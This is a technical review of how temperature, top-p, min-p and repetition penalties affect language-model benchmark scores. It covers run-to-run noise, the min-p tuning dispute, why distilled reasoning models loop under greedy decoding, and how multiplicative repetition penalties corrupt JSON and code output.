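The first sweep varied temperature from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, with top-p held at 0.9. Scores varied by up to 15% (apparently percentage points). Higher temperatures gave better peak accuracy on all three benchmarks, but results also differed more between runs, and the settings with the most repeatable scores had markedly lower ones. One reason a reasoning model can score badly at temperature 0 (greedy decoding) is that it can get stuck repeating itself. The second sweep varied top-p from 0 to 1, with temperature held at 0.8. Scores varied by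 up to 8% and generally rose with top-p, without becoming less repeatable.

Some of this movement is noise. On AIME'24, the 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1-Distill had a standard deviation of 4.8 points between runs in later, standardised tests. Averaging ten such runs reduces this to about 1.5 points, so eleven averages would typically span almost 5 points from lowest to highest even if temperature had no effect. The 15-point swing is far larger than that, but the 8-point swing is less convincing because it is the largest among 27 combinations of model and benchmark. Moving one model between compute clusters without changing the settings also shifted its AIME'24 score by up to 8%. The steady rise with top-p is better evidence of a real effect than the size of the largest swing.

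The top-p sweep also covers values that few evaluators use. At top-p 0, decoding is greedy. Most published evaluations use values between 0.8 and 1, and scores may differ by much less than 8 points across that range.

Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend that evaluators tune temperature and top-p for each model and compare the models at their best settings. This avoids penalising a model for a setting that suits its competitor. It also biases scores upward, because the highest of eleven noisy averages is partly high by luck. With the noise level above, choosing the best-scoring temperature would add about 2.4 points on average even if temperature had no effect. They advise keeping the tuned values fixed across tasks, which limits the bias but doesn't remove it on the benchmark used for tuning.

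Some published gains were no longer statistically significant when the models were retested under standard conditions. The three Open-RS models had been reported to improve on their parent, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B, by 10% to 15%. In the standardised test on AIME'24, they averaged 28.9%, 31.3% and 29.7%, against 28.7% for the parent, and none of the differences was statistically significant. DeepScaleR's gain held up, with a score of 37.0%. The retest changed the prompts, hardware and number of runs as well as the decoding settings, so the lost gains can't be attributed to temperature alone.

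### Where low temperatures did better, or temperature hardly mattered

Older models that were not trained for long reasoning can show the opposite pattern. Nguyen and colleagues, who proposed min-p, tested Mistral 7B, a 2023 model, on the school mathematics benchmark GSM8K with worked solutions. The scores are percentages.

| Temperature | No truncation | Top-p 0.9 | Min-p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 29.56 | 36.09 | 35.18 |
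| 1.0 | 17.51 | 27.67 | 30.86 |
| 1.5 | 0.00 | 0.68 | 18.42 |
| 2.0 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 6.21 |
| 3.0 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Without truncation, raising the temperature from 0.7 to 1.0 lowers the score by 12 points. Adding top-p 0.9 at temperature 1.0 recovers 10 of them. vLLM defaults to temperature 1.0 with no truncation, so an evaluator can get the untruncated score by accident. The effect of each setting also depends on the other. For example, top-p matters more at temperature 1.0 than at 0.7 because a flatter distribution leaves more probability in the tail for it to remove.

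A robustness check in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (Li, Yang et al., 2026) also shows a weak difference between ordinary and reasoning models. It compared greedy decoding with three samples per question at temperature 0.6 and top-p 0.95. Llama 3.1 8B, an ordinary chat model, scored 0.667 on a set of MATH problems with greedy decoding and 0.600 with sampling. DeepSeek-R1-Distill 7B, a reasoning model, scored higher with sampling on the planning benchmark ProsQA, at 0.972 compared with 0.950 for greedy decoding.

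Each test had only 60 questions, so Llama's seven-point gap amounts to four questions. On a quarter of the questions, Llama's three samples did not all give the same answer. If greedy and sampled answers differ in correctness on about that many, 15 questions, and each is equally likely to be the correct one, the net difference would typically be about $\sqrt{15}$, or nearly four questions. The gap could therefore reflect either a real advantage for greedy decoding or chance. Li and colleagues infer from the small gaps that temperature does not fundamentally change the model's reasoning ability. That is reasonable for their purpose, but seven points would be a large gap between adjacent models on a leaderboard.

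Temperature had little effect in a test by Potatmitis, Ramani and colleagues (2025), in *ReasonBENCH*, a study of how much scores vary between repeated runs. They ran GPT-4.1 Nano, a small OpenAI model, at temperatures of 0, 0.35 and 0.7, using three problem-solving procedures. ReAct alternates reasoning with actions such as looking up a document, a version of Tree of Thoughts searches through partial solutions, and Fleet of Agents runs several attempts side by side and keeps the promising ones. The tasks were arithmetic puzzles, college-level science problems and sonnets with a required rhyme scheme.

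The effect on mean scores was reported as marginal. Temperature 0 did not reduce the spread between runs, and in several combinations of procedure and task the spread was wider than at 0.7. Two of the nine combinations could not show any effect, because Fleet of Agents always succeeded at the sonnets and ReAct always failed at them.

This appears to contradict Hochlehnert and colleagues, who got more stable scores at low temperatures, but the set-ups differ enough to explain it. Hochlehnert and colleagues controlled the hardware and software, so greedy runs could be nearly identical. Potamitis and colleagues used a commercial service, where numerical differences remain at temperature 0, and Fleet of Agents makes random choices outside the model. Because Fleet of Agents makes many calls and discards weak attempts, it may also hide the effect of temperature on any single call. Potamitis and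 colleagues tested temperatures only up to 0.7, so their results don't cover the common default of 1.0.

All these experiments used small models. The sizes of the effects may not carry over to the largest current models.

### The min-p dispute and unequal tuning

If sampling settings affect scores, a researcher can make one method look better by tuning it more than the methods it is compared with. The disagreement over min-p is partly about such unequal tuning.

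Schaeffer and colleagues designed their GSM8K experiment to give each sampler the same chance. They tested nine models, each before and after instruction training. For each version, they tried 31 temperatures and six values each of top-k, top-p and min-p, with three seeds per combination. They then drew $N$ settings at random for each sampler, kept the best score, and repeated this 150 times for every $N$ from 1 to 100. This gives the score a researcher could expect to report after trying $N$ settings. They could not sweep plain temperature sampling as widely because it has no second setting to vary.

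Matching $N$ is meant to avoid the bias already seen in choosing the best temperature, since a sampler with 20 tries has more chances of a lucky result than one with two. In Schaeffer and colleagues' first sweep, the choice of sampler made little difference for 15 of the 18 models, and top-p did best for the other three. The min-p authors then pointed out that the prompts followed a format meant only for Llama models, which Schaeffer and colleagues had copied from the min-p authors' own notebook. A second sweep with the standard format gave nearly the same results, except that min-p scored higher for two versions of Google's Gemma 2.

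The unequal tuning occurred in a different experiment, in which a language model judged creative writing. Min-p was tested with about twice as many settings as top-p and about ten times as many as plain temperature sampling. Schaeffer and colleagues also found that the original table reported the higher of two win rates for min-p (52.01% rather than 50.14%) but the lower of two for top-p (50.07% rather than 50.43%). This gave min-p a published lead of 1.94 percentage points. The lead would have been 1.58 points using the higher win rate for both methods, and 0.07 points using the lower one for both.

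A single bad setting can also weaken a baseline. One condition of the original human study set top-p to 0.1, which often leaves only the most likely token. The researchers pooled all conditions into one statistical test, so this weak condition counted towards min-p's advantage. After criticism, they ran a new study with top-p at 0.9 instead.

In the revised version of their paper, Nguyen and colleagues defend comparing samplers at fixed temperatures, arguing that people usually pick a temperature first. They say they also examined the trade-off between accuracy and diversity across settings, and they acknowledge that min-p and top-p perform about equally at temperatures up to 0.5.

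Their own Mistral figures support both sides, because the two groups ask different questions. At temperature 1.5, min-p leads top-p on GSM8K by almost 18 points. But top-p has the best score in the table, 36.09% at temperature 0.7, and min-p's best is 35.18%, a gap within the stated error of 1 to 1.5 points. On GPQA, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science, min-p still scores 24.55% at temperature 3, while top-p falls to 0.46%. However, each question has four options, so random guessing would score 25%. Min-p is the safer choice for someone who needs a high temperature for variety, but these results give no reason to expect a higher score from it when the evaluator is free to choose the temperature.

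Schaeffer and colleagues' benchmark sweep covered only GSM8K, and they call for more research before anyone concludes that samplers are equivalent in general. Given this dispute, a paper that claims one method beats another should state how many settings it tried for each.

### How many runs a comparison needs

Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a model scores higher at temperature 0.6 than at 1.0 on a given benchmark. Let $s$ be the standard deviation of the score between runs at one setting, and $d$ the difference worth detecting. The number of runs needed at each temperature is roughly

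$$R \approx \frac{2s^2(1.96+1.28)^2}{d^2} \approx \frac{21s^2}{d^2}$$

The 1.96 sets the false-positive rate at 5%, and the 1.28 gives a 90% chance of detecting a real difference of size $d$. The formula assumes the same noise at both temperatures and is only approximate when $R$ is small.

Scores for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B on AIME'24 had a standard deviation of 4.8 points between runs. With that much variation, reliably detecting a 15-point difference between two temperatures takes about three runs at each. Detecting a 5-point difference takes about 20, and a 2-point difference about 120. With only one run at each, the better temperature would score higher only about three times in four, even if the true difference were 5 points.

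Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least ten runs for small benchmarks. In this example, ten runs at each temperature give a margin of error of about 4 points on the difference in scores. That is small enough to confirm their largest swings but too large to rank temperatures whose scores differ by 2 or 3 points.

Estimates of $s$ need some care. After running each of their nine models 20 times at one setting, they reported standard deviations of 5 to 15 points. Independent draws on 30 questions cannot produce a true standard deviation above 9.1 points, and they reach that value only if the model has a 50% chance of answering each question correctly. The 15-point figure probably describes the gap between the highest and lowest runs, and no standard deviation in their final results exceeds 9.0. Adding questions reduces the noise quickly. On MATH500, the same 1.5-billion-parameter model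 varied by only 0.3 points, although that estimate comes from three runs.

Potatmitis and colleagues plan for a 5-point difference and calculate a minimum of nine runs. Nine runs are enough to show that a system's noise exceeds 2.1 points, the level above which they consider a 5-point comparison unreliable, but not enough to make the comparison itself. With their assumed standard deviation of 4 points, the formula above gives about 14 runs per setting for that comparison. They used 30 for their main results.

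Extra runs on the same problems reduce only the noise from random draws. An evaluator needs more problems to show that a temperature that does better on 30 competition problems would also do better on another 30. Repeated greedy runs on a controlled machine return almost the same answers, so 64 of them may provide little more information than one. The reliability of a comparison between greedy decoding and sampling therefore depends mainly on the number of problems.

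## Why reasoning models repeat themselves under greedy decoding

The repetition that Holtzman and colleagues measured in GPT-2 became less severe as models grew and their training data improved, but it returned with models that write long chains of reasoning. At low temperatures, these models often repeat a passage until they hit the output-token limit without giving an answer.

### What counts as a loop

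Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, count an answer as looping if it contains the same 30-token sequence at least 20 times. They set the threshold high because valid mathematical work also repeats text. When they lowered it to ten tokens occurring ten times, QwQ-32B's loop rate under greedy decoding rose from 4% to 49%. Nearly all the answers they read that only the looser rule had flagged were false alarms, such as a solution that kept reusing one long algebraic expression. Loop rates from studies with different definitions are therefore not comparable.

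One of their examples is OpenThinker3-1.5B's greedy answer to a problem from AIME 2025. The letters A to L are split at random into six pairs, each pair is written in alphabetical order as a two-letter word, and the six words are sorted alphabetically. The task is to find the probability that the last word contains G. The model correctly counts the ways to pair twelve letters. Its output then states that the two letters of each word are in alphabetical order, expresses doubt about this, goes back to the problem and states it again, several times over. After a little progress, it restates the question several times in slightly different words. When it gets to the pairs that contain G, it returns to the remark about alphabetical order and repeats it until it runs out of tokens. It never works out that the last word can contain G only if no pair has both letters from H to L.

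In this answer, the model repeats the same reasoning in different words before it starts repeating itself word for word. *Circular Reasoning* (2026) found the same order in reasoning models from the DeepSeek and Qwen families, mainly on arithmetic and recursive problems.

### How often reasoning models loop

Pipis and colleagues tested nine open-weight reasoning models on the 60 problems of AIME 2024 and 2025. They drew 20 answers per problem at each temperature from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2, with a limit of 30,000 tokens. They kept each developer's default top-p and top-k and used no repetition penalty. The table shows the share of greedy answers that looped under their usual definition and under a stricter one.

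| Model | 30 tokens, 20 times | 30 tokens, 60 times |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 76% | 72% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 49% | 41% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 37% | 22% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 54% | 41% |
| OpenThinker3-1.5B | 30% | 27% |
| OpenThinker3-7B | 10% | 9% |
| QwQ-32B | 4% | 3% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 43% | 41% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 45% | 42% |

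Because greedy answers to the same problem barely differ, each rate may rest on little more than 60 independent observations. With that many, a rate of 30% has a margin of error of about 12 points, which is too wide to distinguish the two Phi-4 models but narrow enough to detect the larger gaps.

Within a family, bigger models loop less. But OpenThinker3-1.5B loops no more than the 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, so size does not explain everything. Training also matters. Developers made many of these models by distillation, training a smaller model (the student) on answers written by a larger one (the teacher). QwQ-32B, the teacher of both OpenThinker3 models, barely loops. A student that had learned its teacher's probabilities perfectly would loop no more than the teacher, so the gap between the teacher's 4% and the student's 30% must come from errors in what the student learned.

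Problem difficulty also strongly affects looping. Pipis and colleagues ranked the problems by each model's accuracy at temperature 0.8 and compared the hardest third with the easiest third. Under greedy decoding, OpenThinker3-1.5B looped on 51% of its answers to the hard problems and 13% of those to the easy ones. The Phi-4 models looped more on the easy problems. They often found and presented the answer, then kept repeating that they would now write it in plain text, which happens more on problems they can solve.

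Looping in all nine models became rarer as the temperature rose, and it largely disappeared at the higher temperatures. On GPQA, a graduate-level science test, looping in the OpenThinker3 and DeepSeek-Qwen models varied in the same way with model size and between student and teacher. The ordinary chat versions of Phi-4 and Qwen2.5-Math barely looped, perhaps because their training text contains less of the backtracking and restating that reasoning models learn to imitate.

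A greedy benchmark score for one of these models therefore depends on its tendency to loop as well as its mathematical ability, and greedy decoding penalises small distilled models most. Several developers warn users against it for this reason. Larger models can loop too. *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (2026) ran a 26-billion-parameter model 48 times on three prompts chosen because they cause loops. The model ended in a verbatim loop in 17 runs, and in another 17 it was still correcting itself when it reached its limit of 4,000 or 8,000 tokens. Because of how the prompts were chosen, these results don't measure how often the model loops in general use.

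### When the useful step is hard to learn

Pipis and colleagues built a toy problem in which they could list every possible next step and say which ones make progress, which nobody can do for a real model. The problem uses a graph in which a start node leads to a central root node. Five separate branches run outwards from the root, and the goal is at the end of one of them. A small model with about 85 million parameters reads the connections, the start and the goal, and then has to write out a walk from the start to the goal.

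The model learns from example walks that sometimes backtrack, as reasoning does. At every node, the walk moves one step towards the goal with probability 0.7 and jumps back to the start with probability 0.3. Jumping back is easy to learn because the start is given in the input. Moving forward is also easy from most nodes because they have only one way out. The start has five, and to pick the right one the model must trace a branch to the goal before it writes the first step.

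If the model cannot distinguish the five branches, the best it can do is spread the 0.7 evenly over them, giving each 0.14. The jump back to the start still has probability 0.3, so it is now the most probable move. Greedy decoding therefore loops between the start and the root. A model that had learned the example walks perfectly would give the correct branch 0.7, and greedy decoding would lead it straight to the goal.

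Proposition 3.1 in the paper states this in general form. Suppose there are $n$ equally common kinds of situation. In each, the training data shows one useful step with probability $1-p$, and that step is different for every kind of situation. With probability $p$ the data shows an easy step that is always the same. A learner that cannot tell the situations apart fits the data best if it gives the easy step probability $p$ and each useful step probability

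$$\frac{1-p}{n}$$

When a model can't distinguish between $n$ situations that each require a different step, it gives each step its overall frequency in the training data. An easy step available in all of them gets probability $p$, and each of the $n$ other steps gets $(1-p)/n$. Greedy decoding picks the easy step whenever $p$ exceeds $(1-p)/n$, so with $p = 0.3$, three indistinguishable situations are enough. If the easy step also leads back to an earlier point, as restating a known fact does, the model faces the same choice and makes it again. Pipis and colleagues call this risk aversion.

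The trained model's behavior roughly matched this arithmetic. With greedy decoding, it reached the goal in 5.48% of tests, compared with the 20% expected from choosing a branch at random. Shorter branches make the correct exit from the root easier to learn, and with them looping almost disappeared.

The letter-pairing answer provides some evidence of the same mechanism. Pipis and colleagues cut it off where the final loop begins and had both models continue greedily five times. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped every time, and its teacher never did. They then sampled 50 continuations from each model at temperature 0.7 and asked GPT-5 which ones contained a key insight. GPT-5 found one in 34 of the teacher's continuations and 1 of the student's. At temperature 1, the counts were 32 and 8. The student thus reached a key insight more often at the higher temperature, but still far less often than the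 teacher. Because this test covers only one problem and relies on GPT-5's judgment, it illustrates the mechanism but doesn't show how often it causes loops.

### When the same mistake keeps coming back

Loops can also form when no step is hard to learn. In another version of the graph task, the example walk picks one of the five branches at random, follows it to the end, and returns to the root if the goal is not there. A perfect learner would give each branch a probability of 0.2 at the root. The trained model's probabilities were off by about 0.05 in either direction.

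These small errors matter because they tend to persist from one visit to the next. If they changed, the model would try different branches and soon find the goal. In 80% of cases, the model's top choice at the root was the same as on its previous visit. Greedy decoding always takes the top choice, even when the preference is slight, so the model keeps taking the same wrong branch. It reached the goal in 44% of tests and visited the branch it chose most often almost 12 times on average. At every positive temperature tested, accuracy rose to about 99%.

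The model's preference must come at least partly from what it learned, and not only from copying its own last move. Its second choice also stayed the same in 60% of cases, even though greedy decoding never acts on the second choice.

OpenThinker3-1.5B shows something similar on another AIME problem, which asks how many eight-digit numbers using each digit from 1 to 8 once are divisible by 22. The model derives the right condition on the digit sums, misapplies it after fixing the last digit, and concludes that this digit must be 0, which is impossible. It flags the contradiction, starts again and makes the same mistake, several times in a row. It later leaves this loop but then gets stuck checking the same few sums.

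When the teacher, QwQ-32B, was given this answer up to the first contradiction, it found the mistake and solved the problem in all five greedy continuations. When it was given the answer up to the final loop, it got stuck in all five. By then the text contained many repetitions, so a confused context can cause loops even in a model that rarely produces them.

Hard steps and recurring errors can also combine. Suppose the root has ten branches, and the example walk takes the correct one with probability 0.5 and each of four wrong ones with probability 0.125. The model can't distinguish between branches it hasn't tried. After it tries a wrong branch and fails, it can identify that branch and gives it the 0.125 it has in the training data. The remaining 0.875 is spread over the other nine branches, at about 0.097 each. Greedy decoding then picks the failed branch again because it is now the most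 probable. In this set-up, greedy accuracy was 15%, compared with 80% at temperature 1.

All the graph figures here come from a corrected version of the paper. A reader noticed a padding error in the training of the small models, and the researchers retrained them. Some details changed, but the new results still supported both mechanisms. The error did not affect the AIME loop rates.

### Why a loop is hard to leave

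Temperature controls how quickly a model gets out of a loop. Suppose a model is repeating a paragraph, and each repetition contains one point where it could break off and write something new. At that point, the logit of the token that leaves the loop is 2 below the logit of the token that continues it, and all other tokens are negligible. The temperature formula gives the chance of leaving in each cycle as

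$$\frac{1}{1+e^{2/T}}$$

The chance of still being in the loop after 20 cycles is one minus this number, multiplied by itself 20 times.

| Temperature | Chance of leaving per cycle | Still looping after 20 cycles |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12% | 8% |
| 0.6 | 3.4% | 50% |
| 0 (greedy) | 0% | 100% |

The model's logits are the same in all three rows. Chen and Wang (2026) prove in *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?* that the calculation generalises. A model's text is fully predictable while it stays in a loop, so for any sampler, the chance that the loop survives is the product of the probabilities of continuing it at each step.

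Truncation can also remove any chance of leaving the loop. At temperature 0.6, the token that continues the loop in the example has a probability of 96.6%. If the software then applies top-p 0.95, it keeps only that token, and the model loops forever as it would under greedy decoding, even though the temperature is set to 0.6. If the software applies top-p first, as llama.cpp does by default, the continuing token has a probability of only 88% at that stage, so the token that exits the loop is kept and has a 3.4% probability once temperature is applied. Several of the AIME evaluations in the previous section used temperature 0.6 with top-p 0.95.

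The example is optimistic in keeping the gap between the two logits at 2. In practice, as with GPT-2, each repetition makes the next one more likely. Chen and Wang fed eleven open models, with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, sentences repeated up to 200 times and measured how strongly each model predicted the next token of the repetition. After 200 repetitions, the equivalent of the gap reached a median of 6 in the weakest case and 18 in the strongest. With a gap of 6, the chance of leaving the loop at temperature 1 is 0.25% per cycle, so 95% of runs would still be looping 20 cycles later. A higher temperature therefore helps most in the first few repetitions.

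A little repetitive text in the training data may be enough to cause this build-up. When Pipis and colleagues made one in a thousand of the example walks an endless loop between start and root, the trained model's probability of jumping back rose towards 1 as it kept looping. Without those examples, the probability stayed roughly constant.

### Is a higher temperature a cure?

Pipis and colleagues call temperature a stopgap. Raising it makes the model more likely to try a step other than its most probable one, but does not help it learn which step is useful. As evidence, they point out that at high temperatures the OpenThinker3 models hardly loop but still write considerably longer answers than their teacher. In a version of the graph task where the example walks sometimes explored wrong branches, the model that had failed to learn the hard step also took longer than necessary, averaging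 67 moves at temperature 1 compared with 25 for a perfect learner. In the task with five equally likely branches, where the errors were small, the model and a perfect learner both needed about 30 moves, so temperature was an adequate remedy.

If this account is right, raising the temperature should help a model whose probabilities are slightly wrong much more than one whose probabilities are badly wrong. Alimaskina, Rudas and colleagues (2026) came close to testing this in *Extreme Low-Bit Inference in Reasoning Models*. They compressed two Qwen3 models to 2 bits per weight, which distorts the logits, and ran both at temperatures 0 and 0.6. The benchmark appears to be MATH-500, since the accuracies at 0.6 match their results on that test. They counted an answer as looping if a 20-token sequence occurred at least four times within 1,024 tokens, a looser rule than the one used for the AIME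 figures.

| 2-bit model | Temperature | Accuracy | Answers with loops | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0 | 60.6% | 28.8% | 10,248 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.6 | 65.0% | 18.0% | 7,325 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0 | 16.0% | 94.6% | 30,140 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.6 | 17.2% | 90.2% | 28,814 |

The larger model held up better under compression, and the higher temperature removed over a third of its loops. The smaller model had nearly collapsed and kept looping at both temperatures. These results fit the stopgap account, though damage from compression differs from an error in learning. The drop in the larger model's loop rate is too large to be chance on 500 problems. Its 4.4-point gain in accuracy is less certain because each figure comes from a single run. Temperature also matters far less here than compression. At 16-bit precision and temperature 0.6, the two models scored 93.0% and 92.4%.

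*ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026), a benchmark of whether models use the results of software tools correctly, gives weaker evidence. Under greedy decoding, QwQ-32B produced degenerate repetition in 34 of 1,000 tasks. At an unspecified temperature above zero, the number fell to 22, though the drop could partly be chance. Sampling did not eliminate the problem, even though the limit of 1,024 tokens left little room for loops to develop. With sampling, the score on the 750 tasks that required a tool rose from 75.47% to 75.60%, a difference of one task. For a model that rarely loops on short tasks, the choice between greedy decoding and sampling may hardly affect the score.

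Chen and Wang asked two models for structured output such as tables, logs and JSON. They generated 360 answers per setting and counted those that looped until they reached the 3,000-token limit.

| Setting | Qwen3-4B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's settings (temperature 0.6 with truncation) | 59 | 54 |
| Temperature 0.6, no truncation | 53 | 40 |
| Temperature 1, no truncation | 24 | 0 |

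Temperature 1 ended the long loops in Llama's answers, but the answers contained on average 47% of the requested items, down from 66% with the developer's settings. Qwen's average rose from 34% to 40%. A temperature high enough to prevent loops can therefore hurt the same task in another way, and whether it is worth using depends on the model. Repetition penalties target loops more directly but also have side effects.

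### Training models not to loop

If errors in the learned probabilities cause loops, better training should make loops less common, and it did in the graph task with five equally likely branches. Pipis and colleagues changed the example walks to slightly favour unvisited branches, lowering the probability of each visited branch by 0.1. Under greedy decoding, the model trained on these walks reached the goal every time and never tried a branch twice. For real models, they suggest finding the points in a teacher model's answers that a student model learns badly and adding short hints there.

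Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers, does not reliably prevent looping. Phi-4-reasoning-plus, which is Phi-4-reasoning with a little extra training of this kind, looped just as often as the original. The design of the reward may matter more. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B with rewards for individual steps and reported loops in 26.5% of its answers to AIME 2025, compared with 48.1% under an existing rubric-based method. However, the paper also counts an answer as looping if it has repeated headings or more than 20 phrases of self-correction. Before either kind of training, the answers it classed as looping were right more often than the rest, at 25.9% against 16.1%. Many of them therefore can't have been cases where the model got stuck, and the improvement may be due more to tidier answers than to the model getting stuck less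 often.

Two other projects train directly on a model's own repetitions. *DeLoop* (2026) deals with agents, models that carry out a task through a series of actions and sometimes repeat the same action to no effect. It finds cases where an agent looped and later did something else, then trains the model to prefer the later action to the repeated one, given the history before the loop. Failed attempts at the task can also provide training examples, as long as the agent got out of its loop.

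*Jais 3* (2026), the report on a family of Arabic-centred models released in November 2026, describes a separate training stage to reduce repetition, which it calls doom loops. The stage uses Final Token Preference Optimization, a method first used to suppress overused phrases and later adapted to repetition by Liquid AI. Before reinforcement learning, the Jais developers collect looping answers from each model and use them to train it not to repeat itself. They applied this stage to all six models, from 0.9 billion to 375 billion parameters, so even the largest must have produced some loops.

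Such training also affects comparisons between models under greedy decoding. If one developer has trained its model against loops and another has not, the first model's score should drop less at temperature 0, even if the two models perform equally well with sampling.

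## Repetition penalties and their effect on scores

A repetition penalty lowers the logits of tokens already in the text, and anyone running a model can apply one to reduce looping without further training. The penalty changes the logits before the decoder picks a token, so unlike top-p and top-k, it also affects greedy answers.

### Dividing and subtracting

The multiplicative penalty goes back to *CTRL* (2019), a paper on an early controllable language model. Its formula divides the logit of every token generated so far by a factor $\theta$, and the paper recommends about 1.2 with near-greedy decoding. For negative logits this works backwards. Dividing −3 by 1.2 gives −2.5, which makes the token more likely. Patrick von Platen reported the problem to Hugging Face in December 2019 and wrote the fix, which multiplies negative logits instead:

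$$z_i' = \begin{cases} z_i/\theta & \text{if } z_i \ge 0 \\ z_i \cdot \theta & \text{if } z_i < 0 \end{cases}$$

A repetition penalty factor of 1 has no effect. Hollows (2026) found the sign-branched version of the penalty in Transformers, vLLM, llama.cpp and twelve other engines (*Gauge dependence and structured-output corruption in sign-branched repetition penalties*).

Presence and frequency penalties subtract. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the form that OpenAI's interface uses. If token $i$ has already appeared $n_i$ times, then

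$$z_i' = z_i - \alpha\, n_i - \beta\,[n_i > 0]$$

where the bracket equals 1 for a used token and 0 otherwise. The presence penalty $\beta$ is a flat charge, and the frequency penalty $\alpha$ grows with every use. Both are off at 0, so "a penalty of 1.0" means no penalty in one system and a substantial one in the other.

### A wrong token at temperature 0

Suppose a model has worked out a subtotal of 48 and has to copy it into the next line. The token "48" has a logit of 10, the wrong token "49" has a logit of 9.2 and has not appeared yet, and all other tokens have negligible probability. Without a penalty, "48" has a probability of 69%. A repetition penalty of 1.1 divides its logit by 1.1, which lowers it to 9.09, just below 9.2. Greedy decoding then selects "49", and the rest of the calculation continues from the wrong number.

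Adding the same constant to every logit leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, because they depend only on the gaps between logits. But it changes the effect of the multiplicative repetition penalty, whose size depends on the logit itself. In each row below, "48" has a probability of 69% before the penalty.

| Constant added | Logit of "48" | Logit of "49" | "48" after a factor of 1.1 | Greedy choice |
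|---|---|---|---|---|
| +10 | 20 | 19.2 | 18.18 | 49 |
| 0 | 10 | 9.2 | 9.09 | 49 |
| −5 | 5 | 4.2 | 4.55 | 48 |
| −12 | −2 | −2.8 | −2.20 | 48 |

A presence penalty gives the same answer in every row. At 0.5 the model always writes "48", and at 1 it always writes "49".

Two hosts with the same weights start from nearly the same logits, so the problem arises in comparisons between different models. Training fixes only the gaps between logits, so their overall level differs from model to model. Hollows found that the share of used tokens with positive logits ranged from 17% in GPT-2 to 95% in Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. A repetition penalty of 1.3 therefore affects the two models differently.

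To isolate the effect, Hollows ran five models twice with a repetition penalty factor of 1.3, once with 5 added to every logit and once with 5 subtracted. Between 58% and 96% of the greedy tokens differed, compared with none under a presence penalty of 1. These percentages exaggerate the effect, because two texts that have diverged once stay different almost everywhere afterwards. The point of first divergence is more informative, and its median was within the first ten tokens on four of the five models.

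### Text that has to repeat itself

A repetition penalty applies both to loops and to repetition that the task requires. Mathematical solutions repeat numbers from line to line, and programs reuse variable names and indentation. Tool calls, which are a model's requests to outside programs, are usually written in JSON, a data format that repeats quotation marks, commas and braces. In Hollows's test of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming tasks, about 62% of the tokens the model wrote without a penalty were repeats.

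If the required token has a positive logit $z$ and leads an unused rival by a gap $g$, the penalty reverses their order when

$$g < z\left(1 - \frac{1}{\theta}\right)$$

On StarCoder2-7B, another code model, this condition predicted almost perfectly which greedy choices the penalty would change. It also gives the highest confidence a model can have in the right token and still choose a different one because of the penalty. The table lists this limit for a choice between two tokens.

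| Logit of the required token | Factor 1.1 | Factor 1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 71% | 91% |
| 25 | 91% | 99.7% |

The second row is realistic, since the median top logit in Qwen2.5-Coder-7B was 24.8.

Hollows then asked this model for JSON objects that had to match 200 real-world specifications. Without a penalty, 97% of the answers were valid. A factor of 1.1 reduced this only to 95.5%, but 1.3 reduced it to 23%, and most of the answers that were still valid were for specifications with no required fields. Code was more sensitive, and a factor of 1.1 reduced the share of HumanEval tasks solved from 59% to 47%.

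To repair the penalty, Hollows proposes applying the factor to log-probabilities, which don't change when a constant is added to the logits. With this version, 97% of the JSON answers were valid even at a factor of 1.3. But the repaired penalty suppresses less repetition at the same factor, and on six of seven models no factor up to 10 suppressed as much as the ordinary penalty does at 1.3. When Hollows compared the two versions at equal suppression, neither gave significantly better results. Much of the damage therefore seems to come from suppressing repetition, whichever formula is used.

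For the same reason, Hollows goes too far in calling subtractive penalties immune to both problems. They are immune to added constants, but the JSON tests covered only multiplicative penalties, and a presence penalty of 1 also turned 48 into 49 in the example above. A frequency penalty could do more harm in long structured answers, since a penalty of 0.1 per use subtracts 4 from the logit of a quotation mark that has appeared 40 times.

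### What Ollama's default did to scores

Pape and colleagues measured how much Ollama's default repetition penalty lowered scores. They ran three models greedily in Ollama 0.13.5, first with the default factor of 1.1 and then with a factor of 1.0. The scores are percentages.

| Model | GSM8K at 1.1 | GSM8K at 1.0 | GPQA at 1.1 | GPQA at 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B | 61.87 | 73.54 | 27.27 | 28.79 |
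| Llama 3.1 8B | 74.30 | 75.97 | 22.22 | 24.24 |
| Qwen3 4B | 90.75 | 90.75 | 37.88 | 37.88 |

Turning off the repetition penalty raised the DeepSeek model's GSM8K score by 11.67 points, or about 154 of 1,319 questions, and Llama's by 1.67 points. The GPQA gains amount to three or four questions out of 198 and could be chance. The penalty may have reduced the DeepSeek model's tendency to loop under greedy decoding, but on GSM8K any such benefit was smaller than the harm.

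The zeros for Qwen3 4B are harder to interpret. The model's scores may be robust to the penalty, or Ollama may never have applied it. The source code for Ollama 0.9.0 includes a sampler for the company's own engine that has no penalty step. Ollama's *New model scheduling*, from September 2025, lists Qwen3 among the models on that engine and Llama 3.1 as still to come. However, Pape and colleagues report that some of Qwen3 4B's individual answers changed even though its totals did not. A run with an extremely high penalty factor would settle the question, because the output would become incoherent if the engine applied it.

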